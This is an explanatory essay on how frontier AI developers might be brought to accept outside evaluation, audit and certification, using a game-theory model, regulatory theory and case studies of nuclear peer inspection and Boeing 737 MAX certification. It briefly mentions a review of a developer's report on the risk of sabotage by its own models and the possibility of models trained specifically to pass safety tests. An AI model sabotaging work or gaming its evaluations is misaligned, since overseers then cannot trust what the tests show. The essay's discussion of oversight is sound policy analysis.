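# How frontier AI developers can be brought to cooperate with outside certification

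## Why AI developers resist outside standards, and what can change their choice

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta or xAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier while its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. They write the rules, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves. Outside bodies also do some checking, but *Frontier AI Auditing* found that, at the end of 2025, only a few developers took part, all voluntarily, and that the outside bodies depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

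Other industries gave outsiders more power than this, usually after a disaster. The United States began requiring medicines to be approved before sale after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than a hundred people in 1937. Whether AI developers will accept anything similar without a disaster depends a good deal on how burdensome cooperation is and on what their competitors do.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

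An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An evaluation gives the company information, and the company decides what to do with it.

In an audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed Anthropic's internal report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues consider that review one of the first real audits in the field, though at the lowest level they propose.

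A certification is a formal finding that a developer or model meets a standard, with consequences for having or lacking it. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, tests consumer products, and manufacturers pay for its approval where buyers avoid goods that lack it. A government can attach harsher consequences by setting a deployment standard, which a model must meet before anyone releases or uses it.

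People use these terms loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, use "evaluation" for the study of whole organizations as well as models. Certification differs most from the other two in what happens after a bad result, so it helps to check this for any scheme.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, has described the lighter end of this range. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for outsiders. The first is confirmation, in which the assessor re-runs the developer's tests or checks whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions. For example, if a company reports that a model falls just short of a dangerous threshold, someone else repeats those tests. The second is robustness, in which outsiders use their own methods, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. The third is supplementation, in which a biosecurity or hacking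 specialist provides expertise the company lacks.

These practices are useful, and confirmation comes close to an audit. But the Frontier Model Forum treats them all as a complement to internal work and sets aside regulatory compliance. It has developers base the timing and depth of outside assessments on what seems likely to give informative results. An assessor working on these terms can advise a company against releasing a model but cannot withhold anything the company needs.

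### What an outside body needs

Anyone can test a released product as a customer. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, an outsider can also examine the model's internals on its own machines. Brundage and colleagues write about the harder case, in which the weights stay inside the company, and they list many things an auditor needs there.

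An auditor needs access to several versions of the model, including one without safety guardrails, which shows how bad things could get if the guardrails failed. The auditor also needs training logs and an account of how the company used its computing hardware, since unexplained computing time may mean there is a model the company hasn't disclosed. The company must also provide incident reports, risk assessments and records of release decisions, and make the people who made those decisions available for interviews. The auditor's own work takes time, a large amount of computing power, and help from company engineers who can explain how the systems fit together.

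A law could compel a company to hand over many of these things. It would do less to prevent the main danger, which is that an outsider assesses one part of the company correctly and draws the wrong conclusion about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. For example, a company may tightly control its public chatbot but not an internal tool with wider permissions. Or it may relax a filter the week after the tests, so the report no longer describes the current product. An auditor cannot ask for an internal tool it does not know about, so either someone inside the company has to disclose the tool or the auditor needs search powers, which no AI auditor had been given by the end of 2025.

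There is no agreement on how much access assessors need. The Frontier Model Forum wants them to receive only the minimum information necessary, with training data and weights protected. Brundage and colleagues want access deep enough to convince a skeptical third party. These positions are compatible for a narrow question, such as whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but they conflict when the question is whether the company as a whole is managing its risks, because nobody knows in advance the minimum information needed to answer it.

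### What cooperation costs

Delay is probably the burden developers feel most. Even a shallow audit takes weeks, and a better one takes months. If a model stays at the frontier for about a year, a three-month wait before release uses up a quarter of that time. A quarter is an upper estimate, because some of the audit could overlap with the company's own testing. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that thorough replication takes staff time and computing resources.

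Developers also worry about losing trade secrets. An assessor who works for several developers could carry ideas between them, and each new person with access is another route for theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research to thieves. Companies in other industries handle similar risks during a merger by using a "clean team", which reads the sensitive files and stays out of decisions where knowing their contents would create a conflict of interest. An AI company can give auditors monitored laptops or have them work on its premises. Anthropic and the UK institute have also tried software from OpenMined, a non-profit, that lets two parties run a test together while each keeps its material hidden from the other, though so far only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

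Developers have legal reasons both to refuse outside audits and to accept them. Privacy law and export controls can limit what a company may show to whom, and after an accident, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a written finding that a safeguard was weak. A favorable audit is evidence that the company took reasonable care. Because a developer has to agree to the audit before it knows the result, a company that is confident in its safeguards has more reason to volunteer than one that has doubts, although the public would benefit more from an audit of the company with doubts.

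Legislators can change this calculation with a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some legal liability if it meets a stated condition. Brundage and colleagues are wary of this approach because they think that giving companies broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

An audit may also benefit the developer by catching a fault before it causes an expensive incident, reassuring business customers, helping the company win government contracts and making it easier to insure. The value of these benefits varies a lot between companies. Safe Superintelligence, for example, does not prioritize selling products, so it gains little from reassuring customers.

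The remaining cost, ground lost to rivals, differs from the others because its size depends on what the rivals do.

### Two developers and a choice

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates this. Developers A and B each have a new model, and each decides, without knowing the other's decision, whether to have it certified or release it uncertified. The numbers represent everything the companies care about, such as revenue, reputation and avoiding accidents.

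| | B certifies | B releases uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| A certifies | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A releases uncertified | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B certifies, A gets 8 by releasing and 6 by certifying. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by certifying. Releasing is therefore A's dominant strategy, better by 2 whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both release and each gets 3, when each could have had 6 if both had certified. This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely prefer that everyone certify.

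Certifying becomes the better choice once the penalty for uncertified release exceeds 2. With a penalty of 2.5, releasing yields 5.5 if the rival certifies and 0.5 if the rival releases, while certifying yields 6 and 1. The threshold applies to the expected penalty, so if the authority catches only one uncertified release in four, the fine has to exceed 8.

By the same arithmetic, a reward for certification also has to exceed 2. It is more expensive to run than an effective penalty, because both companies certify and collect the reward, whereas under the penalty both certify and nobody pays. To get both companies to certify, the reward also has to remain available when both do. Suppose customers pay a premium of 3 to a company only if it is the only one with a certificate. Certifying is now the better choice when the rival releases (4 against 3) but still the worse one when the rival certifies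 (6 against 8), so one company certifies and the other does not. Competitive advantage may therefore fail to produce universal certification, since the advantage shrinks as more companies certify.

The companies could also try to solve the problem between themselves through conditional commitments, which are promises to take a safety measure only if competitors do too. Some developers' promises to pause development have had this form. If A and B both make such a promise, and each can verify the other's conduct before acting, the outcomes with an 8 and a 1 cannot occur. Either both certify and get 6 each, or both release and get 3 each. A loses nothing by making the promise in this setting, because it gets 6 instead of 3 if B also promises, and 3 either way if B does not.

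All of this depends on verification. Suppose B promises to certify but secretly prepares to release, and A finds out in time with probability q. B gets 3 if A finds out and 8 if not, an average of 8 − 5q. If q is above 0.4, that is less than the 6 B would get by keeping its promise. An imperfect check can therefore deter a rival that calculates this way, although A still loses badly when the check fails.

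The same table shows how a company can oppose a law in one state and support a stricter one for the whole country without contradicting itself. A should want a rule that binds both developers, which moves it from 3 to 6, and fight one that binds only A, which moves it from 3 to 1. Industries have asked for rules before. Brundage and colleagues recall that leaders of the American aircraft business championed the federal Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they believed aviation could not reach its commercial potential without it.

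A developer that supports a universal rule may not want it. The developer gives up nothing by supporting a rule that has no prospect of passing, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it wants the rule or only wants to be rid of the narrower one. A large developer that does want the rule may want it because a small competitor could not afford to comply.

### What the numbers leave out

The table's most serious omission is harm to anyone other than A and B. If each uncertified release does 5 units of harm to the public, the table leaves out 10 units when both companies release. This matters for policy because the developers' interests and the public's may differ. If the payoff for both releasing were 7 instead of 3, neither company would want a certification rule, but the public might want one as much as before.

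The table describes a single round, but developers release model after model, and this repetition helps make certifying worthwhile. Suppose each company certifies as long as the other did so last time, and stops for good after one betrayal. Betrayal then brings 8 once and 3 in every later round, while continuing to certify brings 6 every round. Certifying is the better choice for a company that values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before it. If betrayal brought 20 instead of 8, perhaps because the first company to reach some capability keeps the market, the 40 percent threshold would rise to about 82 percent. The penalty needed to deter betrayal of a certifying rival in a single round would rise from 2 to 14. Repetition and moderate fines would therefore do less to encourage certification if AI produces a lasting winner.

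Finally, the table depends on the assumption that a certified model is safer. Nobody knows how well a frontier model's certificate would indicate its safety. If the tests measure the wrong thing, or companies learn to train models specifically to pass them, both developers can get their payoff of 6 without the risk falling.

### Sticks, markets and capture

Scholars of regulation worked on versions of this problem long before AI. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite drew on game theory and studies of regulators around the world to argue for combining persuasion with sanctions. The best-known part of their theory is a pyramid of measures. The regulator starts at the bottom with cheap and gentle ones, such as advice and negotiation, and moves up towards the toughest sanctions if those fail. Braithwaite's later summary, *responsive regulation*, argues that a visible capacity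 to escalate motivates companies to cooperate at the bottom.

In the game above, the capacity to escalate corresponds to the penalty above 2, which nobody ends up incurring. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called the ideal regulator a "Benign Big Gun" and stressed that it needs a range of lesser sanctions as well as the large one. An authority whose only sanction is a ban on a widely used model will hesitate to use it over a late report, and the developer knows this.

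The theory grew out of what Braithwaite had earlier called enforced self-regulation. *Regulatory Theory* describes this as an arrangement in which companies do much of the work while the state sets norms, monitors and enforces. Developers' safety frameworks resemble the company's role. The state's role is harder, because a regulator who cannot tell whether a developer's tests are any good does not know when to escalate.

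Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from this lack of expertise. (Clark works at Anthropic, a company the proposal would regulate.) They think governments cannot turn general goals into technical requirements fast enough, and that leaving the job to industry puts value judgments in the hands of people who answer to no voter. In their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and the companies must buy regulatory services from one of them. The private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve the public goal, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its license. The first version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), already made this point.

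In their worked example, on biological weapons, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts grants licenses on the general principle that a company's tests must give high confidence that a model does not help non-state groups make dangerous toxins, even under the best available attacks. The experts revise what "high confidence" means as the field advances. A testing company that falls short can lose its license, and its clients must then find another licensed company. American legislators have taken up a related idea, the independent verification organization, a private body that the government licenses or approves to certify AI developers or systems.

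One attraction of competing private regulators is that they might invent ways to govern AI quickly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on Hadfield and Clark, suggests that they might discover methods no legislature could specify in advance. But regulators need enough customers, and Hadfield and Clark admit that it would be difficult to sustain several competing regulators in a line of business with two or three companies. Frontier AI is close to that situation. Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. This is true for AI in hiring or banking, but it helps little in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers.

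The other difficulty is regulatory capture, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), following the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, defines as any process by which special interests influence what the state does. Capture can happen without bribery. Officials who know that they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. Rapid change and concentrated resources make this worse. Many of the people qualified to inspect a developer have also worked for one or would like to.

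*Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in markets for private regulation, argues that private regulators would be harder to capture than a public agency, since even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators it might work with. This is not very convincing where the company picks its own regulator, because it then needs only one that is lenient. The study also notes that if being first to market is valuable enough, a company may be able to offer a regulator more for its approval than the government offers.

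Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing its license to keep a regulator honest, and on rival regulators to expose one that cheats. They concede that none of this works unless the government pays for oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which no government body formally supervised and which the law shielded from liability for their errors. Braithwaite would add public interest groups as a third party, because he holds that regulation conducted between the state and business alone ends in corruption by money. Nobody has worked out how such a group would get access to a developer's secrets.

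### How much an audit can establish

Both the pyramid and the market work only if someone can find out what a developer is doing. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how thoroughly an audit has established this. A level measures the auditor's confidence in a conclusion rather than the developer's safety, so an audit at a high level could find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

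| Level | Length | Main access | What it can still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already in use |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing use, staff interviews | Problems in areas that the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
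| 3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, authority to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring tools, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts have not thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

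The paper describes its cost estimates as loose guesses, and its dates for the two upper levels assume large investments that had not begun. Several of the 48 authors belong to organizations, including METR, that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits. Still, the fees look small beside the other burdens of cooperation, and even a large error in the estimates would not change that.

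At level 1 the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model tested is the one customers get. At level 3 the audit covers the whole company, and someone other than the company must pay for it. At level 4 the auditor assumes that a well-funded opponent is trying to cheat. This level draws on arms control and is meant for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

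For the conditional commitments in the game, two developers that broadly trust each other might settle for level 2. A company that expects its rival to exploit every gap would not rely even on level 3 when the stakes are very high, and level 4 was not feasible in January 2026. The bargain that looks least burdensome to the companies on paper may therefore need the most demanding kind of audit, unless an imperfect check deters well enough, as the 40 percent figure suggests it might.

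### Five questions for every arrangement

Arrangements between developers and outsiders differ in many details, and an arrangement's name is a poor guide to how much it demands. Five questions cover most of the differences that matter.

1. What does the developer give? It may be a login to a finished product, or it may be internal records, staff time and a version of the model without safeguards. An embedded evaluator, who works within the developer's offices and systems as METR has at Anthropic, can see things that a customer never will.

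2. What does the developer gain? In the terms of the game, is there a reward or an avoided penalty large enough to outweigh the advantage of going without, and does it last once rivals have it too?

3. Who chooses the outsider, and who pays? Brundage and colleagues report that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused repeated trouble in other industries. A fee that does not depend on the result is only a partial cure, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract or fear losing access.

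4. Who controls publication? Many agreements are confidential, and a developer may hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove information from the report before anyone outside reads it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and let the company publish a summary, with the auditor attesting that the summary is fair and an arbitrator settling disputes over what to cut.

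5. What follows a refusal or a bad finding? In financial auditing, an auditor who cannot get the evidence says so in the report, and readers draw their own conclusions. A licensing authority can go further and stop a sale. If nothing follows, a developer that expects a bad result does best to decline.

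## Two older industries: peer inspection of nuclear plants and delegated aircraft certification

American nuclear utilities pay for an organization that sends outsiders to watch their control-room crews, question their managers and grade every plant. Aircraft makers need a federal agency's approval before airlines can carry passengers in a new model, but the agency delegates much of the checking to the makers' own employees. The nuclear arrangement is mainly an audit, while the aircraft one is a certification. People in other industries have admired both, and investigators have documented a serious failure in each.

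### How the nuclear industry inspects itself

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission on the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to set and police its own. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit whose board consists mainly of utility chief executives. Every company with a license to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously.

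The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies and described its inspections. A team has about 20 members. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers who join for that one inspection and must come from other utilities.

The team spends two weeks studying data the plant sent ahead, then two weeks on site. There it examines operations, maintenance and engineering, and watches control-room crews respond to simulated emergencies. It also tries to judge whether people at the plant notice problems and fix them. The team doesn't use a checklist, because INPO thinks checklists teach people to tick boxes. The members write up their findings in about a week and may spend another week reviewing them with INPO's president. The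 plant replies with a plan for each problem, and INPO follows the weaker plants more closely, sometimes by arranging for another utility to lend them experts.

Every site used to get this inspection every two years. INPO now alternates a full review by 18 to 25 people with a lighter visit by a team of four, according to its own account in the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It adds people to the smaller team if the plant has been performing badly. Between visits, INPO staff watch each plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

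INPO matches industry salaries, so it has avoided the shortage of expertise common in government inspectorates. Its budget is about $110 million a year, mostly from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has. That averages $5 million for each of its 22 members, close to the "several million dollars a year" that Brundage and colleagues guessed the third of their four levels of AI audit would cost. INPO also expected to borrow about 650 people from the utilities for short assignments in 2025.

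### What a bad grade costs

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It sends its findings to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, and shares any useful lessons with other utilities without naming the plant.

But the chief executives learn one another's grades. According to the National Commission, INPO's president took them into a private room at a conference each autumn and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Those with low grades typically told the others how they were responding, and some received offers of help. At the conference dinner, in front of all the guests, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which a former chief nuclear officer compared to winning an Academy Award. At the time, about 40 percent of plants had a 1 and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4.

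Grades also affect what utilities pay for insurance. They insure their plants against damage and interruptions through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that charges less for sites with top grades. NEIL expects its policyholders to belong to INPO. A utility that left INPO would have to show that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling its cover. As of 2011, no utility had tried this. Losing insurance is the kind of penalty that made certifying the better choice in the previous section's game.

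If a member ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the member's chief executive and then to its board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company, but only the NRC can revoke an operating license. INPO comes closest to certification in training, where a separate board accredits each plant's programs and can put them on probation or withdraw the accreditation.

### Peach Bottom

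The hardest test of INPO's influence was Peach Bottom, Philadelphia Electric's Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. The fullest record is a letter that Zack Pate, then INPO's president, wrote to the company's board. Austin (1988), the utility's president, forwarded it to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found that performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5. The company's managers were defensive about the results, so Pate wrote a special letter to the chief executive and went to Philadelphia to see him in April 1986. In October the inspectors found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November.

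In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they were seeing, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that in March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had at times slept on duty or left the control room area unattended. The NRC confirmed the information and on March 31 ordered the company to shut down the reactors.

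The National Commission later credited INPO's concerns with prompting this order. Pate's letter is probably better evidence, and in it he attributed the NRC's discovery to the engineers. He wrote it within a year of the shutdown and had no obvious reason to play down his own organization's part. The National Commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown. If that rule existed in the 1980s, INPO did not enforce it at Peach Bottom, because the company kept operating the plant for more than a year after receiving a 5.

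INPO had more success once the reactors were shut down. At the chief executive's request, it assembled a five-person industry panel to advise on recovery, though the company then sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. In September 1987 the company's executives publicly told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble was mainly at the plant, not at headquarters. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that a spokesman called the chairman's response the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give. The company's chief operating officer told a panel member that the reaction was about what he had expected.

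That December, INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, and agreed only after Pate argued that a safety organization had an inherent right to the facts. INPO's reviewer found a stack of interview records seven inches thick, with no written analysis. At least one witness described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep. The records also included accounts of video games and rubber-band fights.

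In his letter of January 1988, Pate blamed senior management and called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation." He asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's senior officials. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on January 29 and resigned on February 3, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. The NRC let the plant restart in 1989. The shutdown had cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of the largest fine in the agency's history, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported.

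The episode gave INPO a reputation for clout that was partly deserved. But INPO had identified the problem more than two years before the shutdown, and its private grades and letters had not solved it. The executives left only after a regulator had shut down the plant and INPO had shared its criticism outside the company.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

The National Commission thought INPO appeared to have helped. In the three decades after its founding, plants became more efficient and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the commission reported a sixfold fall since the 1980s in what it called collective radiation accident rates. INPO reported more recently that the median plant can produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows, and INPO says it is finding it difficult to meet its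 goal of halving the number of consequential events.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC was inspecting the same reactors throughout, and utilities also had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and a change in how the NRC weighs risks, without separating their effects. Even Jeff Place of INPO gave utility teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

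The two bodies also rely on each other's work. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined in 1991 whether the NRC relied too much on INPO. It found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had sometimes not issued a safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. Anyone trying to isolate INPO's effect would have to decide who gets credit for preventing an accident when such an alert prevented it.

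INPO's record suggests that an industry-run inspectorate can work well alongside a strong regulator, but it provides little evidence of how INPO would have done alone.

### Hostages, and the cost of secrecy

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the best-known explanation of why utilities accept all this. After Three Mile Island, they understood that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against every plant. Each operator therefore had a stake in how the others ran their reactors. INPO gives the same reason for the industry's continued support, and the National Commission reported that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the industry from expanding for more than three decades.

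Rees's argument explains why utilities would want INPO to exist. It doesn't fully explain why any particular utility would do what INPO asks, because a company can benefit from everyone else's care while spending less on its own. Philadelphia Electric did roughly this for years. The insurance premiums and the meeting of chief executives matter because they make a careless company bear more of the consequences itself.

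The obvious objection to INPO is that it keeps its grades from the public. People who lived near Peach Bottom in early 1986 could not have known that the industry's own inspectors had just given the plant the lowest grade. INPO also expects its members to avoid using its documents in lawsuits, which could deprive an injured person of useful evidence.

INPO defends its confidentiality by saying that inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who would say less if their words might reach a newspaper or a court. This is plausible, but Peach Bottom gives it only limited support, since managers there were evasive even in private. A better defense is that the NRC inspects the same plants and releases inspection reports. If INPO finds a violation of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it and makes sure the NRC finds out if the utility does not. Residents can therefore get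 information from the NRC that they can't get from INPO, which would not be possible in an industry with only a confidential private inspectorate.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

A new airliner needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirming that its design meets federal safety rules. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it delegates. For decades it relied on individuals called Designated Engineering Representatives, who were consultants or employees of a manufacturer. The manufacturer still paid them, but they could approve technical data on the FAA's behalf or recommend that the FAA approve it.

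By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing worked under a broader arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA authorized a unit within Boeing, and Boeing chose and managed the engineers in it. The FAA decided which questions to keep for itself and supervised the unit's work on the rest.

Delegating like this makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the government can't easily match their salaries. In 2011, the National Commission held up the system as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. It noted that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Better engines, training and air traffic control presumably account for much of the drop.

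The same arrangement was in place when Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus's competing A320neo. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), investigators concluded that this pressure led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of a model that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing needed only an amendment to an existing certificate, which the FAA granted in March 2017.

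### What the FAA did not know

The MAX's new engines changed how it handled, and Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020) describes how a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in October 2018. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and helped them. The following day the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed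 in similar circumstances, killing 157 and bringing the total to 346. Regulators then grounded the MAX.

The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about its MCAS software from customers, pilots and the FAA, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. During development, Boeing had made the software more powerful and extended its use to lower speeds. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

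Boeing assumed that pilots who had never heard of MCAS would react correctly if it malfunctioned, although a 2012 simulator session had given it reason to doubt this. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Certification guidance assumed a response in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session and did not report it.

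The committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. Its investigators also criticized what they called conflicted representation, in which the people representing the FAA worked for Boeing. Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons and had cooperated fully with the inquiry, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so it is not neutral, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

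Delegation is only partly to blame, because a government engineer would also have depended on Boeing to say that MCAS had changed. Delegation added a group of people who knew some of the facts and had a duty to the regulator, but whose careers depended on a company that was in a hurry.

Boeing and the FAA said the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee accepted that this might be true but thought it made matters worse, because an aircraft model that met the rules had crashed twice in less than five months. A valid certificate can provide little assurance about dangers that the rules do not cover.

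Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and they face penalties for hiding them. The FAA must approve each employee whom a large manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and the law forbids the company to interfere with that person's work. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical new features.

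Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA still needed the manufacturers' expertise. An expert panel created by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against these employees, but that retaliation was still possible, for instance through their pay or their place in the order for layoffs.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues use other industries to argue for AI audits. They point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that letting companies assess themselves has gone badly in other industries. The National Commission was more hesitant about borrowing from another industry. It thought oil companies had the money and the motive to copy INPO, but it saw enough differences between oil drilling and nuclear power to caution against adopting the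 model wholesale. AI is even less like nuclear power than oil drilling is in at least one respect, the intensity of competition.

The shared reputation that Rees describes among nuclear utilities applies only partly to AI developers. A catastrophe involving one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure may send customers to a competitor. Boeing faced the same risk, since an airline that distrusted the MAX could order from Airbus. Utilities competed little in INPO's early years, and even now they compete only in some places.

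Rivalry also makes it harder to copy INPO's use of visiting peers. A utility engineer who inspects another company's reactor may take home a better maintenance procedure, and neither company minds, but a Google engineer who inspected OpenAI would see a direct competitor's secrets. AI companies would more easily accept permanent inspectors under strict confidentiality rules, but those inspectors would lose touch with current practice sooner than visiting peers would.

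A regulator with the power to act mattered in both industries. The NRC could shut down Peach Bottom, and the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX had it known more. No American agency licenses frontier models in this way. The National Commission warns about relying on voluntary oversight to fill such a gap. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, and its chairman ended the program in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

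Insurers might supply some of the missing pressure. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), cites nuclear power as a precedent for requiring frontier developers to carry insurance, and expects insurers to monitor their clients and encourage safer practice. But frontier AI has no equivalent of NEIL, the nuclear operators' mutual insurer. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle these requests quickly and to insist on explicit cover when they buy from frontier companies. A mutual insurer with only a handful of developers as members would also be fragile, since one very large claim could exhaust its funds.

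The inspector's independence is easier to arrange. Under SUBSAFE, the US Navy's program for keeping submarines watertight, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and another office enforces the safety rules. Boeing's arrangement, by contrast, put the schedule and the approval under the same employer. The Navy set up SUBSAFE after losing the USS Thresher in 1963, and by 2011 it had not lost a submarine that the program had certified.

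For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a body to audit the auditors. The government would approve that body's standards, and the body could revoke auditors' accreditation. A simple way to pay for this, modelled on INPO, is for every developer to contribute to a common fund and for the inspectorate to assign the teams. INPO does not campaign for nuclear power, and the AI fund would also have to be kept separate from lobbying. In the oil industry, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote the safety standards and lobbied for the companies, and an industry representative told the National Commission that its standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator".

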